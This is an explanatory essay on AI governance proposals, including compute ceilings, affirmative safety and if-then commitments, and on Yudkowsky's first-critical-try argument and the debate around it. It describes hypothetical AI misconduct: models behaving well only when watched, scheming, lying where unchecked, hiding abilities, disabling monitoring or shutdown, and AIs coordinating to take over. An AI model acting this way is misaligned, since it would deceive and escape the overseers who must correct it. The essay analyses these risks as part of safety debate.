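Governments have made little progress towards such an agreement. UN talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to keep talking for two more years and no commitment to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Three days later, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that the Secretary-General was still asking countries to develop a framework for AI risks.

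The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a broader restriction, a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The non-profit published the statement in October 2025 with signatures from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 71,000 people had signed it by July 2026.

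Developers can't tell from the statement which training run would break the ban before they start it. Scher and colleagues present their draft agreement as one way to implement such a ban, with the cap on computation as the measurable part.

The conditions for lifting the ban are also hard to measure, since someone would have to decide when scientists agreed and the public approved. The whaling moratorium stayed in place even after the scientific work meant to replace it, a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects science alone to settle the matter. The statement is at least explicit that scientific agreement would not be enough.

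### Showing safety first

A regulator could instead leave computation uncapped and require developers to demonstrate safety before they proceed. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe and that developers show their risk is below it. Their illustrative maximum is 1 in 100,000 for both AI-enabled biological weapons and a widespread loss of control over AI. They borrow the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect reactor core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

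Like an if-then commitment, this proposal concerns the danger from a model, so somebody still has to assess the model. But a developer whose tests fail or are inconclusive must wait, just as crews must wait if they cannot show that a higher ceiling is safe. The remaining danger is that a test could wrongly suggest a model is safe.

Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency plans. In one suggested test, developers would have to tell two models apart by examining their internal workings, because the models give identical answers. One follows instructions sincerely, while the other has learned to follow them only when it thinks someone is watching. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on the detailed workings of models that could yet meaningfully strengthen an argument for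 safety.

The figures are the hardest part. If a developer runs n independent trials without a failure, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 by testing alone would therefore take about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure. A regulator would also have to say what the figure covers. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each model separately and companies released a hundred such models a year, the combined yearly risk could reach about 1 in 1,000.

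The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged the methods of the time too immature to produce good quantitative estimates. If regulators had required such estimates then, affirmative safety would have amounted to a ban. If regulators accept qualitative arguments instead, the strictness of affirmative safety depends largely on who judges those arguments.

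### When an escape clause empties the limit

People who set a limit often add an escape clause, because the limit may cost more than they will bear. Conservation economics has a well-known example. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a "safe minimum standard", under which people would keep a living resource above the point where reversing its decline becomes impractical. Richard Bishop restated the rule for endangered species in 1978, saying that society should keep to the standard unless the cost is unacceptably large.

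Suppose saving a species would cost $10 million, and economists can identify only $2 million in benefits. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor letting the species die out. The safe minimum standard would require saving it unless society found $10 million too much to pay, because nobody can bring the species back if it later proves more valuable.

This clause makes the limit ineffective unless someone decides beforehand how much sacrifice is too much. A limit changes what people do only when they have to give something up to follow it, so if any substantial sacrifice counts as unacceptable, the clause suspends the limit whenever it would have an effect.

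An independent judge can help. In 1978 the US Congress created a committee of senior officials who could exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. The committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter, partly because the dam looked like a poor investment even without counting the fish. The exemption process had worked as intended, but it could not bind Congress, which then exempted the dam through a spending bill, much as it later did for the lobster fishery.

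The escape clause in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper applies when a developer without a similar commitment is close to building a more capable model. A company that stops may prevent little harm if a reckless rival builds the same model anyway.

This clause leaves the limit with little force when a company has many rivals. Suppose five other companies are close enough to matter, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping similar commitments. The chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the company would have an excuse to drop its own about two times in three. With ten rivals, it would have one about nine times in ten. Karnofsky expected any given AI ability to become cheaper and more developers to enter, which would make the clause easier to use over time. A company that drops its commitments also becomes a rival without them, which can give the others the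 same excuse.

Even when a reckless rival exists, joining the race can add to the danger. If each unsafeguarded model had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a second one would raise the chance of at least one disaster from 10 to 19 per cent. To justify dropping its limit, the company would need some reason to think its own model would make the rival's less dangerous. A narrower clause could require an outside body to confirm both that the rival was close and that dropping the limit would reduce the overall risk.

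The MIRI draft has no such clause for companies, but governments could face the same choice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### What the law enforces

The EU AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois set no ceiling on training computation or model capabilities. The EU Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For the most capable general-purpose models, it uses computation only to decide which developers have extra duties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer may still train the model but must assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

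Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. A company that signs must write a safety framework, state how much risk it would accept and not proceed if the risk is higher. The company therefore sets the limit, but the European Commission can challenge its judgement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but there is no fixed point at which it must do so.

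AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois became the third state to pass such a law in July 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its own threshold, but raising the threshold first is not in itself a violation. New York came closer to a real limit in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

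Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The table compares how these laws and proposals use such figures.

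| Text | Status | Operations | What happens above the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10²⁴ | Nobody may carry out the run |
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵ | The developer has extra duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10²⁶ | The bill covers the developer |
| Aguirre | Proposal | 10²⁷ | Nobody may carry out the run |

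As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from adding their own duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), one of its sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand, which would make the federal requirements a minimum.

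## What does the first-critical-try objection claim?

New Zealand's Supreme Court was willing to let a salmon farm grow in stages, but only if people could remedy any harm before it became irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that nobody can meet such a condition with an AI able to kill everyone, because if its safeguards fail, no one will be left to improve them.

Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2022 list of dangers and returned to it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares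 do not claim to be certain of this. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they compare the title to what someone might say on seeing a friend lift a vial of poison.

### The argument in five steps

The argument concerns alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If developers keep making AI more capable, they will eventually run one that could kill or permanently disempower everyone if it tried.
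2. If it tries, people will not get a second attempt.
3. Developers must therefore rely on alignment methods that they have tested only on AIs too weak to do this.
4. A weak AI under test and a strong AI in use differ in ways that affect whether those methods work.
5. Nobody understands AI well enough to predict the effects of all these differences.

Yudkowsky concludes that the methods will almost certainly fail the first time everyone's survival depends on them. The first three steps establish only that developers have one attempt, which would also be true if the task were easy, so his pessimism depends on the last two steps.

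For the fourth step, Yudkowsky uses an analogy with money. Lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he would steal a billion, because he can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. Similarly, a weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot defeat humanity, so people learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do if it could win.

Tests can also miss differences between test conditions and real use that don't involve deception. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, built up in the pipes over eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but not in eleven months of weightlessness.

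NASA at least knew the relevant physics almost exactly. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand the inner workings of their models far less well, and that a lethal AI will differ from a safe one far more than space differs from a test chamber. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing. She would refuse, because those methods start from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and no one has such a design for the virus. He thinks building a superintelligence with today's methods is the same kind of problem.

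### The Viking 1 lander

Yudkowsky's fullest example of an irretrievable mistake comes from Viking 1, one of two landers NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s. By his account, the engineers knew they could never reach the lander to repair it, so they built it to accept new software by radio. It worked on the surface for six years before its battery began to deteriorate seriously.

On 11 November 1982, controllers sent the Viking 1 lander a software update meant to stop it from draining its battery below a minimum voltage. But the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and with the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

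Radio updates could correct many kinds of error, but not one that disabled the radio link. Yudkowsky compares the updates to an aeroplane's wings, which keep it up without abolishing gravity, so it falls if they fail. The lander was still out of reach, and the engineers could work around this only while the link worked.

AI developers can also correct a model after they start using it. They can monitor it, retrain it or shut it down, but only while these mechanisms work. Monitoring can have gaps, as METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. Unlike a battery update, a sufficiently capable AI might disable these mechanisms on purpose.

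Yudkowsky makes the same argument against the hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. His main reply is that if people rely on this plan and it fails, they will not be able to try another. He also thinks it would fail, because the AIs would do better by making a deal that left humans out.

The Viking example shows how people can lose the means of repair, but not how often that happens, since Yudkowsky chose it because the repair went wrong. The engineers also had a good reason to act. A commenter on his essay points out that fully draining a battery of that type ruins it, so leaving the old software in place could also have ended the mission.

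### Why surviving small errors is not enough

Yudkowsky accepts that people will make many mistakes with AI and survive nearly all of them, but says this does not make the project as a whole repeatable. Someone starting a shoe company can throw away a bad shoe and make a better one, but she usually cannot start the company again after the money runs out. He calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a whole project is recoverable because many of its parts are.

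If developers make a hundred serious errors, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being recoverable, the chance of recovering from all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The developers would learn from almost every error, but they would still be more likely than not to make one that ended the project.

The result depends entirely on the assumed 99 per cent chance of recovering from each error, though. If that chance is 99.99 per cent, the chance of recovering from all hundred errors is about 99 per cent. Yudkowsky's reply shows that surviving small errors does not guarantee safety, but it gives no reason to prefer 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent as the chance of recovering from each one.

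### Carlsmith on what makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined the idea in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He observed that people make critical tries all the time. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water, for example, relies on the assumption that it contains no deadly poison. If she is wrong, the mistake will kill her before she can learn from it, but she has no reason to worry because the assumption is almost certainly true.

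In general, an action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if it relies on that assumption and would be disastrous if the assumption were false. Carlsmith's second example is a small experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment caused an eruption that wiped out humanity, the experimenter could not learn from the mistake, but the experiment is still acceptable if the evidence makes such an eruption extremely unlikely.

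A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised the related doubt that calling AI a problem with only one try might add nothing to calling it an extinction risk, since extinction is always irreversible. Another commenter answered that a try is critical when the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. On this definition, deflecting an approaching asteroid is more like meeting a deadline, because if the first mission fails, people can send a second one as long as there is time. But if they switch on a superintelligence and it turns against them, it can stop them from building a better one.

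Carlsmith then asks how people get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing. He answers that they practise where the stakes are lower, in conditions similar enough to the real ones. AI developers can also learn from failures that do not kill everyone. For example, they might catch an AI trying to take over and study what happened. He thinks the real worry is that such lessons will not be enough, which is a different claim from saying that a critical try will occur.

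He also pointed out that success on an uncertain try does not always depend on skill. An AI might pretend to share its developers' aims to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Today's training methods might produce schemers unless somebody finds a way to prevent it, or they might rarely produce them. In the second case, even mediocre developers would succeed. But if they couldn't tell which case they were in, he would still find it extremely frightening for them to go ahead.

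### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower humanity if it tried. People are safe before then because AI cannot defeat them, but afterwards their safety depends on it not choosing to. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind | When AI has it | Can people avoid it? |
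|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | A single AI could take over without help from other AIs | Yes, in principle, and they should try |
| Coordinated | A group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | Harder, though people might prevent or delay it |
| Short-term correlated | Humans would lose power if enough AIs separately sought it within a short time | Hardest of the four |
| Long-term correlated | The same, but over a longer time | Easier than the short-term kind |

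These views assume that people build superhuman AI agents, since they could avoid all four by not building any. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they work towards the same outcomes in the world, so a "single" AI could run on a very large number of computers.

People could avoid the unilateral kind by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI. This would be difficult if an AI could copy or improve itself much faster than anyone could respond. Carlsmith still thinks it is possible, as long as power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving.

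The best defence against one superintelligent AI, however, may be other superintelligent AIs. A company might need one to stop another from hacking its systems, or to check work that no human could understand. The more people rely on such guards, the more power AIs collectively hold, and the guards might join the AI they are supposed to restrain. People could reduce this risk by using defences they can verify themselves, or by denying AIs private channels to coordinate through. Carlsmith thinks denying them these channels could be important while AIs are only somewhat superhuman, but expects it to be difficult with much more capable ones.

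AIs could also take control from humans without agreeing to act together. If people need a month to contain an escaped AI and can deal with only one at a time, they can handle two escapes six months apart but not two in the same week. Carlsmith therefore considers the long-term kind easier to avoid. Attempts could coincide because a war or natural disaster gives many AIs an opportunity at once, or because one AI's visible attempt prompts others to join in the hope of sharing power if it succeeds.

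The four kinds may not cover every way of losing control. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that people might lose meaningful control before any AI could seize it, because progress in AI favours arrangements that leave humans out. AIs might gain a decisive advantage only later, as a result of that loss.

### How much can anyone learn beforehand?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of Yudkowsky's list from the same year. He thought AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup. But he accused Yudkowsky of often switching between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepted, and the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which he rejected.

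Yudkowsky denies making the second claim. In 2026, he wrote that NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes and that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without that knowledge, but that NASA had still not learned enough. He also denied wanting developers to work out alignment from pure theory. The 2022 list supports him on this point. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems".

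Several commenters on the 2026 essay concluded that both sides think experiments on weaker AIs are useful but disagree about whether the results will be enough. One compared the dispute to a conversation between two people who sell paintings to pay their rent. If one asks whether they will sell enough this month, explaining that sales bring in money does not answer the question.

On the other side, Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky came up in the discussion, thinks each level of AI ability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can change this probability substantially. How much it changes depends on how long developers have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time and how closely those AIs resemble the stronger ones. He complained that Yudkowsky often explains how such work could fail but rarely addresses the best reasons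 to expect it to succeed.

Christiano gave some of those reasons in 2022. Developers do not have to train a weak AI and then trust the result in a vastly stronger one, because they can keep training the AI as its abilities gradually increase. They can study deception in models before deception becomes dangerous. He also expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, so people would not have to solve the whole problem alone.

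These reasons are plausible, but gradual progress helps only if each step provides evidence about the next. A commenter who mostly sides with Yudkowsky compared the problem to the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs at one-tenth and then two-tenths of full power would not remove that fear unless someone could explain why a safe small explosion is evidence about a large one. The manager who moved from 40 to 45 one unit at a time had the same problem.

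Christiano's charge was therefore unfair to what Yudkowsky had written, but rebutting it does not prove Yudkowsky's conclusion. A failed space probe shows that careful preparation can fall short, but we cannot infer from it how far AI developers' preparation will fall short. Yudkowsky's essay gives no estimate that would settle this.

### Failures that trial and error hides

People usually learn from trial and error because a failure forces them to notice that something is wrong. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that this may not happen with alignment. He expected that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so they might not have to confront it until too late. He thought this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, while the scientific problem remains more tractable.

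A developer that relies on visible failures fixes only the faults that cause them. If a model has twenty serious faults and the tests can reveal only twelve, the developer might repair those twelve and get a perfect score with eight faults remaining. It would have gotten the same score if the model had started with only twelve faults. The perfect score might also make it harder for staff to argue for a delay.

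Training can hide a fault instead of removing it. Suppose an AI sometimes lies to its users, and its developers train it against each lie they catch. It may become honest, or it may learn to lie only when nobody can check. Either way, the developers would detect fewer lies. Christiano himself thought that, beyond some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of aims would behave well in training because doing so would help them keep their influence.

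Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence would not naturally arise in AIs too weak to be dangerous. He guessed that around half would first arise only after AIs had begun to deceive their developers. Christiano granted that developers who failed to solve deception would not notice the other problems, but he did not think this really changed the overall odds. He reasoned that failing to solve deception would kill everyone anyway, while developers who solved it could go on to study the rest. This reasoning assumes that developers can tell when they have solved deception. If they wrongly believe they have, they will study the remaining problems using evidence that the AI has shaped to mislead them.

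Christiano also doubted that AIs would conceal how capable they were, because developers constantly train them to produce impressive results and so select against those that hold back. This is a good reason to expect early signs of dangerous ability, but it is less reassuring about an AI's aims, since an AI can do excellent work while hiding what it would do with more power.

People may draw the wrong lesson even from a failure that everyone sees. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* imagined a series of clumsy takeover attempts by early AIs. Companies would treat each one as a security problem, improve their security and appear to have solved it. The attempts would make people less worried about AI while giving later AIs examples to learn from. According to another comment, people might instead treat an attempt that killed someone as an alarm and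 respond forcefully, though the response could still come too late.

### Three separate claims

The objection combines three claims, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

One claim in the objection is that people will at some point run AI that could permanently defeat them. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect this if development continues. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to keep any single AI from reaching that position, but that some group of AIs will probably reach it eventually. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats it as an open question whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

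Carlsmith warns that people may not know when the first critical try is happening. There may be no definite moment, because an AI's chance of defeating humanity if it tried could rise gradually from one model to the next. If the chances for four successive models were 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent, people could reasonably disagree about which was the first critical try. They would also have to estimate those chances without letting any of the models try.

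Developers can make a critical try while believing they are still at a safe stage. If they run a model because their tests suggest it could not defeat them, their safety depends on those tests being right. Carlsmith counts this as a critical try too, with respect to the claim about the model's capabilities. If people could reliably recognise beforehand when an AI would become able to defeat them, they could at least stop short of that point, even if they had no idea how to align such an AI.

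**Earlier evidence will not carry over well enough.** A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that being "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit does something no rocket has done before. But if ten identical capsules have made the trip to the space station safely, the next one to carry astronauts there is hardly a first try, even though its passengers have never flown in it. The commenter thought superintelligence was fairly close to the first rocket, partly because an AI, unlike a rocket, may be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently.

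The same commenter guessed that people would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through one critical try if their only other handicap were ordinary overoptimism. But there could be several critical tries, as each generation of AI helps to build a stronger one. If the odds were two-thirds each time and independent, the chance of getting through two tries would be 44 per cent, and through three, 30 per cent. For companies that race each other with their current plans, the commenter put the risk of failure at 80 or 90 per cent. These figures are guesses, and they would change a great deal if lessons from the first try made the second much safer.

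## Do ceilings and if-then commitments answer the objection?

Either design could answer Yudkowsky's objection by stopping developers before they reach a critical try. It is less clear whether either would help developers recognise the danger or make lessons from weaker AIs apply to stronger ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of both designs against all parts of the objection, so any verdict is partly an inference from how they work.

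### What a ceiling can prevent

If a cap on training computation is low enough, and every developer keeps to it, nobody will build an AI able to defeat humanity while the cap lasts. This holds even if people could not recognise such an AI, but the cap must be below the amount of computation at which one would appear, and nobody knows what that amount is.

Scher and colleagues want governments to choose it before there are clear signs of danger. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, anyone with a copy can run it, so governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. That would take more intrusive inspections. A model that could do much of the work of AI research might also find training methods efficient enough to make up for a shortage of chips.

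Even under a low cap, an AI could become dangerous, and people who relied on the cap might not notice. The draft agreement counts the operations used in training, but developers have also learned to improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could undermine their plan, and that an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation.

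Making everyone comply is also hard. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The whaling moratorium survived Japan's departure because Japan's catch of a few hundred whales a year did not threaten whales everywhere, but a single country that left an AI agreement could endanger everybody.

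The draft lets people keep their existing chips to go on using today's models, so a government that broke the agreement would already have much of what it needed and might not take long. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept.

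### What an if-then commitment can prevent

An if-then commitment prevents the crossing only if the tests give a warning in time and the developer then stops. Suppose the tests have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the first dangerous model, and the developer has an 80 per cent chance of stopping when they do. The commitment then works 72 per cent of the time. Perfect tests would raise this only to 80 per cent. Every other developer close to the same point would also have to detect the danger and stop.

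The developer also has to recognise the danger just before it arrives, which Carlsmith warns people may be unable to do. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky describes such a plan failing, though he uses the example to show that a country gets only one try at a war. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along most of its borders, but left a gap at the forested Ardennes. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days to cross the forest, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through too quickly, and France fell.

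The plan for the Ardennes was in effect an if-then commitment. The commanders planned to respond when the enemy appeared, relying on an estimate of how much time they would have. Yudkowsky adds that they had ignored war games suggesting that Germany might attack through there.

AI developers rely on similar estimates. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) argues that the developers have no good grounds for these estimates. MIRI published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The essay examines the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in early 2025, most of which have since changed.

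Their main complaint is about false negatives, where a test fails to flag a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the company could investigate an alarming result and overrule it, but it had no way to discover that a reassuring result was wrong. It would therefore tend to correct only the errors that held it back. OpenAI also planned to test a model at least every time its effective computation more than doubled. Collman and his co-authors replied that nobody can rule out a dangerous new ability appearing after a smaller increase, such as 50 per cent.

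A list of thresholds may also leave out a route to the same harm. A model might help someone engineer a deadly pathogen because it has practical knowledge of biology, can learn almost any skill, or is good at planning and delegating. If any one of these could be enough, there is no single minimum set of abilities to test for. Collman and his co-authors compare developers to people crossing a minefield. Most of the frameworks were designed to avoid the mines that companies could detect, but included almost nothing about how to avoid the others.

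They want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, including risk from sources it has not thought of. They also want each company to say how often it expects its tests to miss something and how much remaining risk it would accept. They expect others to dispute the numbers, and consider that a reason to publish them.

Companies have since answered part of this criticism. OpenAI's current framework treats a test result as a lower bound on ability, and Anthropic now publishes assessments of overall risk. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so even a company that expects false negatives may not know how many to expect.

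### Karnofsky's case for iteration

In *Developing AI Risk Management*, Karnofsky (2024) defended publishing frameworks before they were rigorous. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky begins by arguing that mature methods for assessing AI risk could easily take decades to develop. Risk assessors in nuclear power concentrate on a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core. AI presents a much wider and vaguer range of dangers, many of them from models that do not exist yet, so assessors have no past cases to calculate frequencies from. Some people would delay AI until the methods mature, and others would delay regulation, but Karnofsky finds both options unappealing and unrealistic.

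Karnofsky proposes that companies develop risk management as they develop software, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He thinks the realistic alternative to a vague commitment is usually no commitment at all, so critics should worry less about whether a framework is rigorous and more about how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. By that standard the companies were not doing especially well in 2024, and Karnofsky noted that they had published few revisions.

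The approach has had some success, as with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaking. Anthropic could find many of the faults by letting people attack the defences, and it could usually still repair them after an attack succeeded.

But iteration is trial and error, so it works only if someone survives the errors. Karnofsky nearly conceded this in 2024, when he wrote that it might be impossible to get good evidence about some dangers until there were models that clearly posed them, and that the risk might be significant by then. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his defence of Anthropic's revised policy, he added that some key risks may appear only in highly advanced systems, which would make them hard to study and fix beforehand.

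He also gave up the idea of a single "risk line". Early advocates of if-then commitments imagined that a model would cross a line early enough for a company to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He now expects a long period of uncertainty, like the one that followed Anthropic's biology tests, in which nobody can show convincingly that the risk is either low or high. Many decisions about whether to stop may come during that period.

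Karnofsky and his critics also disagree about how safety work reduces risk. He thinks many modest improvements each make a catastrophe somewhat less likely. Collman and his co-authors think that against a superintelligence, guarding against almost all catastrophic threats still means losing, because one remaining gap could be enough. An imperfect framework that lowers the risk from 20 to 15 per cent is a large achievement if Karnofsky is right. If his critics are, the same work might lower it only from 95 to 94 per cent, and a company would do much more good by stopping. These figures are illustrative, and neither side has the evidence to replace them with measured ones.

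### The decision to go further

A temporary ceiling postpones the critical try until people raise the ceiling. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting their proposed restrictions. Researchers should have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, and there should be an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence with due caution.

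Researchers would have to gain most of this experience with AIs below the ceiling. The first AI above it would show whether their methods still worked, so people would face Yudkowsky's problem again, though perhaps with much better methods. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty in those terms, but it follows from their conditions.

A developer that resumes after a halt is in a similar position. The break-out tests that OpenAI ran before it resumed training in October 2026 gave good evidence about the agents that took part, but weaker evidence about the models it would train next.

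Choosing the height of a ceiling also involves a trade-off. A lower ceiling leaves a wider margin for error, but the AIs that researchers can study beneath it may have little in common with the ones people are worried about. A ceiling helps meet one of the conditions Sam Marks set for learning from weaker AIs, because it gives developers more time, but it doesn't help with another, because it doesn't make those AIs any more like the stronger ones.

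### Twenty safe steps

Suppose governments raise a ceiling twenty times and nothing goes badly wrong. They might think the record shows that the twenty-first step is safe. To see how much it shows, assume that every step carries the same unknown chance p of an irrecoverable failure, independently of the others. The chance of twenty safe steps in a row is then (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

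p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If the true failure rate were 14 per cent a step, people would still get through twenty steps without a failure about one time in twenty. A record of twenty steps without a failure therefore rules out only rates above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For comparison, the forum essay *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* puts the risk of core damage at the best operating nuclear reactors at about one in a million a year.

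The next table shows how many safe steps it would take to rule out lower rates. The last column applies if each step doubles the computation used in training.

| Safe steps so far | Highest failure rate per step still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence | Total growth in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 32 times |
| 20 | 14% | About a million times |
| 100 | 3% | About 10³⁰ times |
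| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10⁹⁰³ times |

Nobody could build the computers for the last two rows. Smaller steps would give a longer record, but reaching the same level would take more of them. A clean record therefore cannot by itself show that the next large increase is safe enough, even under the generous assumption that every step is alike.

The 95 per cent figure is confidence in the classical sense. It measures how unlikely a process with a rate of 14 per cent or more would be to produce a record this good. It is easily misread as the probability that the rate is below 14 per cent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) stresses that these two meanings of "confidence" are very different.

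Calculating the probability of failure requires people to state what they believed about the failure rate before the first step. If they thought every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, twenty safe steps would leave a 1 in 22 chance (4.5 per cent) of failure on the next step. The chance of at least one failure in the next twenty steps would be 20 in 41, or about 49 per cent. More optimistic starting beliefs would give lower figures, but much of the reassurance would come from those beliefs.

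### When the steps are not alike

Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that the steps are alike. He argues that statistical guarantees apply only when test conditions match those of real use, so no number of survivable trials can guarantee anything about the first lethal one.

Engineers sometimes reuse evidence after conditions change, and their methods show what this requires. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and must now drive in summer. An assessor wants to know how confident she can be that the car will fail in fewer than one in a thousand summer driving situations.

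She begins 80 per cent confident that the failure rate in each season is below one in ten thousand. She is also 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because hazardous situations make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. Many detailed sets of beliefs would fit these two statements, so the method uses the least favourable one.

After 200 summer situations without a failure, her confidence is at least 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 safe winter situations raises it to about 89.9 per cent, which is about as much as 120 summer ones would. Further winter driving would add less and less, because her uncertainty about how the seasons compare limits what she can learn from it.

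Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do not apply this to AI development, where two differences would make it harder to use. The assessor keeps the same car when the season changes, whereas developers replace one model with another. She also has weather and traffic data to support her belief that summer is no worse. A stronger AI could do more harm than a weaker one if its aims were wrong, so developers would need separate evidence that it was no more dangerous, which they lack.

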